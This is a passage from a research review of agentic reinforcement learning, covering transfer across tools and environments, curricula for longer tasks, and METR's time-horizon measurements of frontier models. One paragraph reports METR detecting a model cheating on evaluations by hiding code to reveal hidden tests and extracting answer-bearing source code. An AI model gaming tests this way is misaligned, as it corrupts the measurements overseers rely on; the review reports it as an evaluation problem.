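A smaller experiment does separate the two stages. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training with synthetic tools that share neither subject nor format of arguments with the tools in the test benchmarks. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 models directly, and also after fine-tuning on a set of 1.5 million real tool-use trajectories:

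| Training | BFCL v3, 7 billion parameters | ACEBench, 7 billion | BFCL v3, 14 billion | ACEBench, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 42.6% | 56.5% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 57.0% | 41.8% | 59.5% | 48.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 57.2% | 51.2% | 59.9% | 59.3% |
| Both | 59.1% | 53.9% | 62.1% | 61.8% |

Reinforcement learning alone raised all four scores, while fine-tuning alone lowered both ACEBench scores. Skills learned through reinforcement learning with one set of tools can therefore help with another. This makes it more plausible that reinforcement learning contributed to the Surge AI results, though fine-tuning can also account for most of a gain, as it did for a small model in *EnvFactory*. The synthetic-tool experiment used the same short function-calling prompt in training and testing, so the models had to handle new tools but not a new way of calling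 them.

### A new subject or a new harness

Two further studies help to separate the effects of the interface from those of the task. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, then tested them with the same tool on general questions, many of them scientific. For a chemistry question about gas pressures, for example, a model could write a short program to find the equilibrium.

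After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2% on three sets of general questions, compared with 44.7% for an ordinary version that answered without tools. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 51.8% to 62.0%. Giving the ordinary models a code interpreter had lowered their averages to 38.7% for the smaller and 46.6% for the larger, so the training evidently taught the models to use it. But some of the gain may come from practice at mathematical reasoning, and each task involves at most a few tool calls.

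*Playing with Fire* instead kept the task the same and changed the harness. The task was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The researchers built three harnesses, which they call scaffolds, that differ in how much of the game's state they show the model and how much it has to work out itself.

A 4-billion-parameter model made large gains at Hanabi in the information-rich harnesses where it trained, but the gains did not carry over to a harness that required basic knowledge of the game. Further training in one harness could also make the model worse in another it had already trained in. A 120-billion-parameter model, which played better before training, improved in every held-out harness. The researchers conclude that transfer depends on competence before training, though the two models also differ in size.

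The researchers trained the small model on 10,000 exercises in working out hidden information from Hanabi games, at which it had almost never succeeded. The skill did not carry over to a new harness without further training, but reinforcement learning that combined these exercises with rating moves then needed only about half as many steps to reach the same reward. On hard logic problems unrelated to Hanabi, the share solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 15% to 37%, and to 61% after further Hanabi training. A test of immediate transfer can therefore miss a benefit that appears only when training continues, and the same may be true of reasoning training.

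### What model developers report

Several developers report that training on code and search improves other abilities. *GLM-4.5* (2025) states that reinforcement learning on web search and software repair also improved general tool use and performance on Terminal-Bench, but gives no figures. The developers still trained the model separately on function calls, so the transfer was evidently not enough for their purposes. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports broader gains, stating that training on over 100,000 code tasks also improved performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning.

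DeepSeek added environments for general tool use to its agent training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports training on 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 software tasks, 5,908 code-interpreter tasks and 4,417 tasks in 1,827 synthetic environments, such as one for planning a trip under a budget. The tasks in synthetic environments made up about 5% of the total. The finished model scored 45.9% on MCP-Universe and 38.0% on MCP-Mark, two benchmarks whose tools and environments DeepSeek had left out of reinforcement learning.

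The paper takes these scores as evidence that the model's reasoning strategies generalise. But the scores compare the model with its competitors, not with an earlier version of itself, so they do not show how much this training added. They also do not show which part of the mixture helped.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of general tool training. Its developers took a model already trained to follow instructions and trained it further with reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks in synthetic MCP environments. Its score rose from 34.95% to 42.75% on MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many tools, and from 74.0% to 83.8% on the retail part of τ²-Bench. They placed this stage before training on code and search because they considered general tool use a skill the other stages depend on.

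Knowledge of how environments behave may transfer as well. The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's action, rather than acting itself. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on command-line data alone, its score on command-line data rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose on software projects (52.0 to 63.5), search (20.2 to 32.0) and MCP tools (53.5 to 58.5).

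The developers attribute this to general knowledge about how errors spread and how one state leads to the next. But the starting model had not been trained in this kind of prediction, and the gains in the other areas appeared within the first ten steps, so much of the improvement may have come from learning what the prediction task required. Better prediction also doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose better actions.

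### Why the results disagree

The main experiments differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Training | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 3 and 7 billion | One of five environments | The other four | +3.3 and +3.4 points on average |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 billion, after warm-up | One of four environments | The other three | About −4 points on average |
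| Mehta and colleagues | 122 billion | Examples, then reinforcement learning, on 363 office tasks | Five outside benchmarks | +2.8 to +9.6 points |
| *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | 7 and 14 billion | Synthetic tools, reinforcement learning only | Two benchmarks with other tools | +3.1 to +8.6 points |
| Chen and colleagues | 7 and 32 billion | Mathematics with a code interpreter | General questions | +8.5 and +10.2 points, compared with no tools |
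| *Playing with Fire* | 4 and 120 billion | Hanabi | Hanabi in a held-out harness | No transfer for the small model, gains for the large one |

Even the same pair of environments can give opposite results. Training on ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model by 5.7 points but lowered the score of Liu and colleagues' warmed-up model by 7.8 points. The two teams used different model families, and their starting models had learned WebShop in different ways.

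There is little evidence that model size affects how well skills transfer. In Xi and colleagues' study, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models had nearly the same average gain in new environments, and the synthetic tools helped the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models by similar amounts. Only the Hanabi study compares a small model with a very large one, but the large model also started with more skill.

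Starting skill probably matters when an environment requires knowledge the model lacks, as in Hanabi, but it is a poor general predictor of transfer. In experiments by Xi and colleagues, the larger model began with similar scores in WebShop and SearchQA, yet training in other environments raised its WebShop score by an average of 3.9 points and left its SearchQA score unchanged. The office-trained model gained more on SWE-Bench Pro, where it started at 20.5%, than on Terminal-Bench 2, where it started at 44.9%.

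Training on several environments has better support, provided there are enough of them. Adding a second environment raised the average gain in unseen ones by less than half a point. *LatentGym* (2026), which trains models on series of related games with a shared hidden pattern, found a larger effect. Models trained on three of four environments earned an average of 14% more total reward in the fourth than the untrained model did. Reward rose whichever environment was held out, with the largest gain, 21%, in the word-guessing game Hangman. *Connect the Dots* (2026) also reports some improvement in unseen environments after training Qwen3-8B on series of tasks, but describes its results as preliminary.

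In *Agent-World*, scores rose as the number of environments grew into the hundreds, although fine-tuning may account for some of the increase. The decline after repeated passes through the 363 office tasks also suggests that new tasks help more than further practice on old ones.

Shared interfaces explain more of the pattern than any other single factor. Gains were clearest when models called tools in the same way but the tools or subject changed, as in the experiments with synthetic tools and with the code interpreter. In the office-task study, the largest gain on an outside benchmark was on the one that shared tool servers with the training. Transfer was weakest between simulators with their own commands and types of feedback, and it failed for the small Hanabi model even though the game stayed the same.

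But shared interfaces can't explain every result, since training on SearchQA improved performance on WebShop's shopping tasks. No one has tested the effect of interfaces directly by training the same model on the same tasks through one interface and through many. The office-task study also differed in training only a small set of added weights, which tends to preserve existing abilities, and in stopping after one pass through the data. Either choice could have prevented some of the damage that Liu and colleagues saw.

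If interfaces are the main barrier, developers can lower it by connecting most software through a common standard such as MCP and training agents on many tools. Agents would then meet fewer unfamiliar environments, even if their skills did not become much more general.

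## Whether training on short tasks prepares agents for long ones

Question (c) also covers whether an agent trained on short tasks can do longer ones. When each attempt takes two days, a few hundred updates take months, so developers would save a lot of time if most of the training could use tasks that take minutes.

Long tasks usually differ from short ones in more than length. *The Horizon Gap* survey separates three things that "long-horizon" often covers: the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and whether the system keeps information from one step or session to the next. A long software project tests all three, so researchers who want to study length alone have to hold everything else fixed.

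### Puzzles that differ only in length

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), Kim, Cho and colleagues built tasks in Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Within each domain, the tasks share decision rules and differ only in how many actions they require. If each action in Sudoku fills one cell, for example, a puzzle with 15 empty cells takes three times as many actions as one with five, but the rules for choosing a number are the same.

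Increasing task length alone, without changing the reasoning required, made reinforcement learning severely unstable. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a summary of the study, training of the main model, Qwen3-1.7B, collapsed on the longer tasks. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to exploration and credit assignment, which both get harder as tasks get longer.

The remedy in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* was to reduce the number of decisions. Its lay summary reports that two methods worked well: dividing the goal into subgoals, and giving the agent macro actions, which bundle several steps into one. The agent in the earlier example gets each step right 95% of the time and completes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. If each macro action covers five steps and the agent chooses it correctly 95% of the time, the task takes 20 decisions and the agent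 succeeds 36% of the time. The share of groups of eight attempts with no training signal then falls from 95% to 3%.

Macro actions, which bundle several steps into one, help only if choosing the bundle is easier than choosing each step separately. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will get five in a row right 77% of the time, so a five-step macro action makes the task harder if the agent gets it right less often than that. Someone also has to know which steps belong together. That is fairly easy in a puzzle, but in an unfamiliar software project, bundling five commands would prevent the agent from reacting to the output of the first.

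Models trained with reduced horizons also did better on longer versions of the tasks without further training, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalisation. This suggests that an agent may be able to carry out a task too long for it to learn from directly. An agent can carry out a task if each decision stays reliable, but to learn from the task it must succeed often enough for training to reinforce those successes. According to labindex, training eventually collapsed when the researchers lengthened the tasks again during training.

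However, Sudoku is a favourable case. The board always shows the current position, so an agent has little to remember no matter how many moves it has made.

### Chains of school mathematics problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked school mathematics problems from GSM8K so that each answer supplies a number for the next problem. In one chain, the first answer is that a babysitter earns $10. In the second problem, a wallet costs ten times that amount, and the answer is that a girl saving for it needs $5 more. The third problem uses that 5 as the number of pages in a letter, and the model has to work out how many pages the writer produces in a year. The reward depends only on the last answer.

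The model writes the whole solution in one response, so this is reasoning training and not agentic RL. But the chains allow a clean test of length, because the individual problems stay easy. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chains of one problem, then two, and so on up to five, with 200 training steps at each length. They compared this curriculum with three other ways of using the same amount of compute:

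| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Increasing length | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

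Training on single problems barely improved the model's performance on chains of problems, but training on progressively longer chains improved performance at every length, including chains of eight problems, which were not in its training data.

### Reliability on one step and at depth

If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems would solve 68.5% of pairs and 56.7% of triples. The untrained model solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require skills that single problems do not, such as keeping track of intermediate values. They write the chance that the work is still correct after step j as:

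sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

Here p is the model's reliability on a single problem, and σⱼ is the extra reliability it needs at depth j. If σⱼ is 1 at every depth, this reduces to p^T, the formula given at the start. If σⱼ is below 1, a model can fail long chains even when p is close to 1.

The table gives a rough estimate of σⱼ. Training on increasing lengths raised the estimate from 0.51 to 0.79 at the second problem and from 0.40 to 0.60 at the fourth. The estimate hardly changed at the third (0.69 to 0.72) or the fifth (0.64 to 0.61). The largest improvement was at the second problem, where the model first has to insert an earlier answer into a new problem. Some of what it learned may be how to read this unusual format. Inserted answers can also produce awkward numbers, which would make the later problems harder for reasons other than depth.

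### Why the order of lengths matters

Motwani and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of training, that starting with long tasks is exponentially wasteful. Let qⱼ = p × σⱼ be the chance of getting step j right when everything before it is right. A chain of H steps earns a reward with probability:

s_H = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_H

An update's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of attempts times s_H. If every q is 0.8, a 50-step chain succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, and every ten additional steps multiply the attempts needed by about nine. The improvement available from a perfectly accurate update also shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer.

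A curriculum avoids this by adding one step at a time and moving on only when the model has nearly mastered the new step. To complete 50 steps half of the time, the model must get each step right about 98.6% of the time. When it starts on step 50, it already gets through the first 49 at least half of the time. Even if it gets the new step right only 80% of the time, at least 40% of its attempts succeed, instead of one in 70,000.

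The number of attempts needed per update then grows only in proportion to the length of the chain. It grows because longer chains require higher reliability at each step, and as the model nears that level, it has fewer failures to learn from. The total training needed is polynomial in H. Rewarding every correct step has the same effect in the theoretical model, since training again progresses from the early steps to the later ones.

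The proof's most important assumption is that each depth has its own parameters, so training on shorter chains can improve p but never σⱼ at a greater depth. In this model, training on short tasks doesn't teach the extra skills that longer ones require. The developer still has to train at every length, and the curriculum only makes that training feasible.

The proof also assumes that the model sometimes gets each new step right from the start, that it doesn't forget earlier steps, and that the gradient for a step doesn't shrink too quickly as the model masters it. If the model always fails at step 20, the curriculum can't move past that step. Each shortened task also needs its own grader. The first three problems in a chain have an answer to check, but the first third of a software project may have nothing to test. And because one error ruins a chain in this setup, the proof doesn't cover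 recovery from errors, which accounted for much of the benefit of agentic RL in earlier experiments.

The experiment did not follow the procedure in the proof either. The model moved to longer chains after 200 steps whether or not it had mastered the shorter ones, and its accuracy on pairs was only 56% when it started on triples. In the random-mixture run, accuracy on pairs fell from 35.1% to 12.7%. A shortage of successes does not easily explain this drop, because the mixture included many short chains that the model could solve.

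### From chains to other reasoning tasks

The model also improved on problems that were not built as chains. After the full curriculum, its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 64.2% to 69.2%, compared with 66.2% after ordinary training on single problems. On the 2024 AIME, its score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training. The AIME score doubled, as Motwani and colleagues emphasise, but the model solved fewer than two more problems out of 30, averaged over 32 attempts.

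Results varied on tests outside mathematics, none of which involved acting in an environment. Accuracy on propositional logic rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 12.4%. Scores on Hash-hop, which requires a model to follow links through a very long text, rose from 16.0% to 18.7%. Scores on geometry and a game-simulation task fell slightly.

The trained model also kept its lead on chains of six to eight problems with up to 128 attempts. The researchers take this as proof of new capabilities. But a modest gain in reliability at each step can compound into what looks like a new ability, as in the earlier example of an agent that recovers from more of its errors.

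### Longer chains and stronger models

*R-HORIZON* (2025) tests stronger models on chains of harder problems and counts an attempt as correct only if every answer is right. On problems from the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 87.3% on single problems to 24.6% on chains of five. If errors were independent, accuracy on the chains would have been about 51%.

The shortfall isn't always so large. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model scored 69.2% on chains of five problems from the 2024 AIME, close to the 72% or so expected if its errors were independent. On chains from the 2025 exam, it scored 29.2%, compared with an expected 67%. Each exam has only 30 problems, so a few that the model handles badly in chains could produce much of the difference between the two exams.

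The poor results had several causes. Models often stopped early and answered only some of the problems. They also spent too much of their reasoning on the first ones. When they checked their work, they usually checked only the current problem. On web-search tasks, many reasoning models did badly at every length because they had lost the ability to call tools.

The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's responses, with GRPO on chains of different lengths. The averages below cover four sets of competition mathematics. In the column for chains, the chains have eight problems for MATH-500 and two for the other sets:

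| Training problems | Average, single problems | Average, chains | MATH-500, chains of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 20.1% | 11.8% |
| Single | 74.3% | 21.3% | 8.4% |
| Chains of two | 76.1% | 36.5% | 21.4% |
| Chains of four | 73.7% | 43.2% | 50.6% |

Training on single problems again improved results on single problems but barely helped with chains of problems. Training on chains of two or four improved results on chains of eight, and longer training chains helped more. Since the model already solved 93.6% of single MATH-500 problems before this training, most of its gain on chains of eight must have come from handling the sequence better. Part of that gain may reflect simple habits, such as leaving enough room in the response for the last problem.

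### Giving an agent more actions as it learns

Length poses a further problem for agents because they decide when to stop. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) varied how many actions a web agent was allowed, rather than how many its tasks required. The agent, based on Gemma 3 12B, learned by imitating its own successful attempts and ignoring the failures, a simple form of reinforcement learning.

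The first experiments used WebArena, a set of simulated websites on which most tasks take about six actions. When training limited each attempt to 5 actions, the agent learned quickly and then got worse. In tests, which allowed up to 30 actions, it often stopped too soon. With a training limit of 20, it learned slowly. Some successful attempts included random clicks and needless returns to earlier pages, which the agent at first learned to repeat.

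The researchers therefore raised the limit during training, from 10 to 20 to 30. On WebVoyager, a set of 427 tasks on real websites, they compared this schedule with fixed limits:

| Limit during training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% |
| Always 10 actions | 59.1% |
| Always 30 actions | 45.2% |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% |

Training with a high limit from the start made the agent perform worse than it did with no training. It took more and more exploratory actions without getting closer to an answer. When the limit rose during training, the agent's attempts first became shorter, then longer as it learned to go back and search again when it got stuck. It also wrote less reasoning before each action.

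The effect depended on the website. On a recipe site, where the agent has to compare many pages, the rising limit raised the success rate from 25.7% to 57.1%. On GitHub it lowered the success rate from 54.8% to 45.2%, because the agent sometimes left for a search engine instead of using the site's own filters. These figures are rough because there were only about 33 tasks per site.

The best schedule is also uncertain. On WebArena, raising the action limit quickly gave a success rate of 32.25%, while adding one action per round gave 29.5%. The difference is less than two of the 62 test tasks, and the slower schedule had reached only about 20 actions when training ended. BudgetMix, described earlier, picks limits at random throughout training and also works, so varying the limits may matter as much as the order in which they are used. *KLong* (2026) applies a rising limit to much longer work.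 It first fine-tunes the model on long trajectories split into pieces, then gradually extends the time allowed for each attempt.

### When the agent's view grows with the task

The next two studies use supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Each training example contains the action to copy, so sparse rewards and poor credit assignment cannot explain any failure on longer tasks.

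Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, trained Qwen models on chains of operations such as sorting or filtering a table. At each step, the agent sees every table produced so far and two candidate actions. It has to choose the one that comes next and write the tool call. These are the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with 20 test tasks at each length:

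| Training | 4 actions | 8 actions | 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-action tasks | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Tasks of the same length as the test | 20 | 20 | 17 |

Training on four-action tasks did not prepare the model for 16-action tasks, although it could learn the longer tasks. Accumulated errors were not the main reason. When Nie and colleagues placed the agent in a correct state at each later step of a 16-action task, it chose the right action from two candidates only 50.4% of the time, about what chance would give.

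The likely cause was the growing number of tables. An agent trained on four-action tasks had never seen so many at once. When the researchers hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next action, the same model chose correctly 98.3% of the time at those later steps and completed 18 of the 20 tasks.

The compact view also helps the agent by showing which tables matter. Naming the relevant tables while leaving everything visible improved performance but didn't close the gap. The problem also occurred in the other direction. In each of three runs, models trained on 16-action tasks with the compact view completed all 50 test tasks in that view and none in the full view. Their learning was tied to how the state was displayed, even when the task length stayed the same.

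This may explain why training on short tasks helped with Sudoku and failed here. A Sudoku board stays the same size, but a record of tables, files or search results keeps growing. If so, developers could make long tasks look more like short ones by removing old material, as the search agent described earlier did with its tool results. But that agent did not have a view prepared using knowledge of the right next step.

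Larger models may have less trouble. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 16 of 20 sixteen-action tasks in the full view without training on these workflows. Training that model on compact states in ScienceWorld, the simulated science laboratory, improved its choices in both views, so the failure does not always occur.

### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, asked how much of a long example an agent needs to see. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on command-line work by a stronger DeepSeek model, keeping only the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens (approximately) of each trajectory. They then gave each version eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench:

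| Tokens kept | Training time | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 hours | 24 | 78 |
| 8,000 | 22 hours | 25 | 97 |
| 12,000 | 35 hours | 29 | 111 |
| 16,000 | 51 hours | 26 | 110 |

Agents shown only the openings of trajectories tended to stop too soon, as did the web agent trained with a limit of five actions. Longer examples contain more failed commands and repairs, and the number of successes that involved recovering from a failure rose from 61 with the shortest examples to 82 with 12,000-token examples.

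Beyond that point, the agents used more turns without succeeding more often. The average successful attempt lasted 10.8 turns at 12,000 tokens and 12.7 at 16,000. Dang and colleagues call this over-persistence and suggest that the later parts of trajectories vary so much that the model needs more examples to learn from them. The evidence for a best length is fairly weak, though, because the number of successful attempts was nearly the same and the error ranges cover repeated tests, not repeated training.

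The long examples worked better when training began with short openings and then moved to the continuations to which the partly trained model assigned the highest probability. Successful attempts at 16,000 tokens rose from 110 to 126, and there were still 122 with half of the long examples. Starting with short openings therefore helped here too, but the model still needed some long examples.

### From coding tasks to multi-hour projects

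Mehta and colleagues' experiment with Kimi K2.7 Code, discussed earlier for its use of partial credit, is the most realistic test of longer work. Unlike their office-task study, it used only reinforcement learning. The model was trained on 1,700 expert-written tasks, first on 1,000 changes to existing software projects and then on 700 command-line tasks.

On the software changes, breaking an existing feature cancelled all the partial credit, as described earlier. The command-line tasks had no such penalty. The team tested the model on six outside benchmarks, two of them in harnesses that it had not used in training:

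| Benchmark | Before | After | 95% range for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (new harness) | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon (new harness) | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

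SWE-Marathon is the most direct test of task length. Agents have up to 10 hours to build complete systems, such as a copy of an existing product. Experts estimate that some of its tasks would take a person 400 hours. No training task was close to that size, yet the model went from completing one of the 20 projects to five.

Four extra projects are not enough to be sure of a gain. Mehta and colleagues report a p-value of 0.089, so a difference this large could arise by chance about 9% of the time if training had no effect. Each version attempted each project only once. Scores can also vary without any training: the untrained model scored 26.5% on DeepSWE in the team's own run but 31.0% on the public leaderboard.

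The evidence for an overall improvement is much stronger. The team counted Terminal-Bench 3 and Terminal-Bench 4 as one set of tasks because the second is a revision of the first. Across the resulting five sets, the combined gain would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001), and it remained significant on the three sets that appeared after the team had collected its training tasks. But these results all come from a single training run, and the baseline for Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes only from outside testers. Surge AI's commercial interest is another reason to want an independent replication.

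The SWE-Marathon gain, if it is real, could come mostly from a general improvement in reliability rather than a special skill at long projects. If failures occur at a constant rate during a task, and training reduced this rate as much on SWE-Marathon as on shorter work, then the improvement on SWE-Bench Pro would raise a 5% score to about 8%, the one on DeepSWE to 12%, and the one on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 22%. The observed 25% is not far above that range, given so few projects.

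The trained model's median attempt was also shorter, falling from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. If each step had a 99.5% chance of success, cutting 150 steps to 98 would by itself raise the success rate from 47% to 61%. The model may thus have gained some of the benefit that macro actions provide in puzzles, without anyone defining which steps to bundle.

To see what else had changed, the researchers compared attempts at the same tasks before and after training. In one task with 20 requirements, the untrained model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed them all. In a SWE-Marathon project, the trained model had to write a decompressor but had no compressed files to test it on. It wrote a compressor first, then checked that its decompressor recovered the original files.

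Checking work against every requirement helps on a task of any length but matters more on a long one, where an early error can spoil hours of later work. However, the researchers mostly looked at tasks that the untrained model had failed and the trained model had passed, so the trained model was bound to look more careful. The training tasks were also fairly long by the standards of most experiments discussed here, and each attempt could use the model's full context of 262,144 tokens. The study therefore shows that practice on fairly long tasks may help with much longer ones, but not that a model can learn to manage a 10-hour project from problems it solves in a few steps.

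## What the record of frontier models shows

Frontier models' scores do not isolate the effect of reasoning training from that of agentic RL, but these models have a much longer public record on long tasks than the experimental models discussed so far. METR has published time horizons since 2025 for models released as far back as 2019.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's success from the time people need. If a task takes people time t, the agent's chance of completing it is:

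P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at four hours and b at 1, an agent completes half of four-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

A four-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they typically finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who knows it well might need much less time. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

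Each task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one problem reveals another.

### From minutes to days

The first five rows of this table come from METR (2026), which enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

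| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
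| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had inflated its estimates for recent models by up to about a fifth, so the 2025 values may be a little high.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days. Among models released since 2023 it doubled every 131 days, and among those released since 2024 every 89 days. Doubling every 196 days means growing 3.6-fold in a year, and doubling every 89 days means growing 17-fold.

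METR extended its tests again on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This doubling time is a little longer than the 89-day estimate, but it still means tenfold growth in a year.

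### How precise the estimates are

The January set has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of them and estimated the times for the rest. To place a model accurately, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and the best models of 2026 fail few tasks. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide, and why METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on that set unreliable.

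The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR moved to the larger task set, its estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days on the old set.

Errors in the human times seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts were counted. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could change too, but testing this requires data that METR has not released.

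Cheating can distort a horizon estimate far more than any of this. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such attempts. The gap is 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if horizons double every 89 days.

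METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they are too contrived to provide much evidence about real jobs, and that METR's sample of human workers is small and biased. METR acknowledges that a program can score every task, that none involves other agents, and that very few penalise a single mistake. This leniency may favour models with agentic RL, since the small models that Zhu and colleagues trained improved mainly at recovering from errors. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on tests.

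Time horizons are also growing outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including computer use and self-driving, and found similar exponential trends, but with horizons of very different lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### What a constant failure rate would predict

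Ord's half-life model assumes a constant failure rate, so an agent's chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could therefore achieve 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

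Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR publishes no time horizons for success rates as high as 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

The 80% horizons allow a rough test of the half-life model. METR originally gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The actual figure was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Opus 4.5 failed more short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and completed more very long ones. Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to the model's prediction. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, and the model predicts about 5.

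The mixture of easy and hard tasks that Zhao described could explain Opus 4.5's curve, and METR's results for GPT-5 show such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

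A single half-life therefore cannot describe all tasks, although each task could still have its own. A 50% horizon also depends heavily on which tasks suit a model. An agent with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at one two-hour task and always fail at another, so running it again after a failure often won't help.

### Why progress sped up

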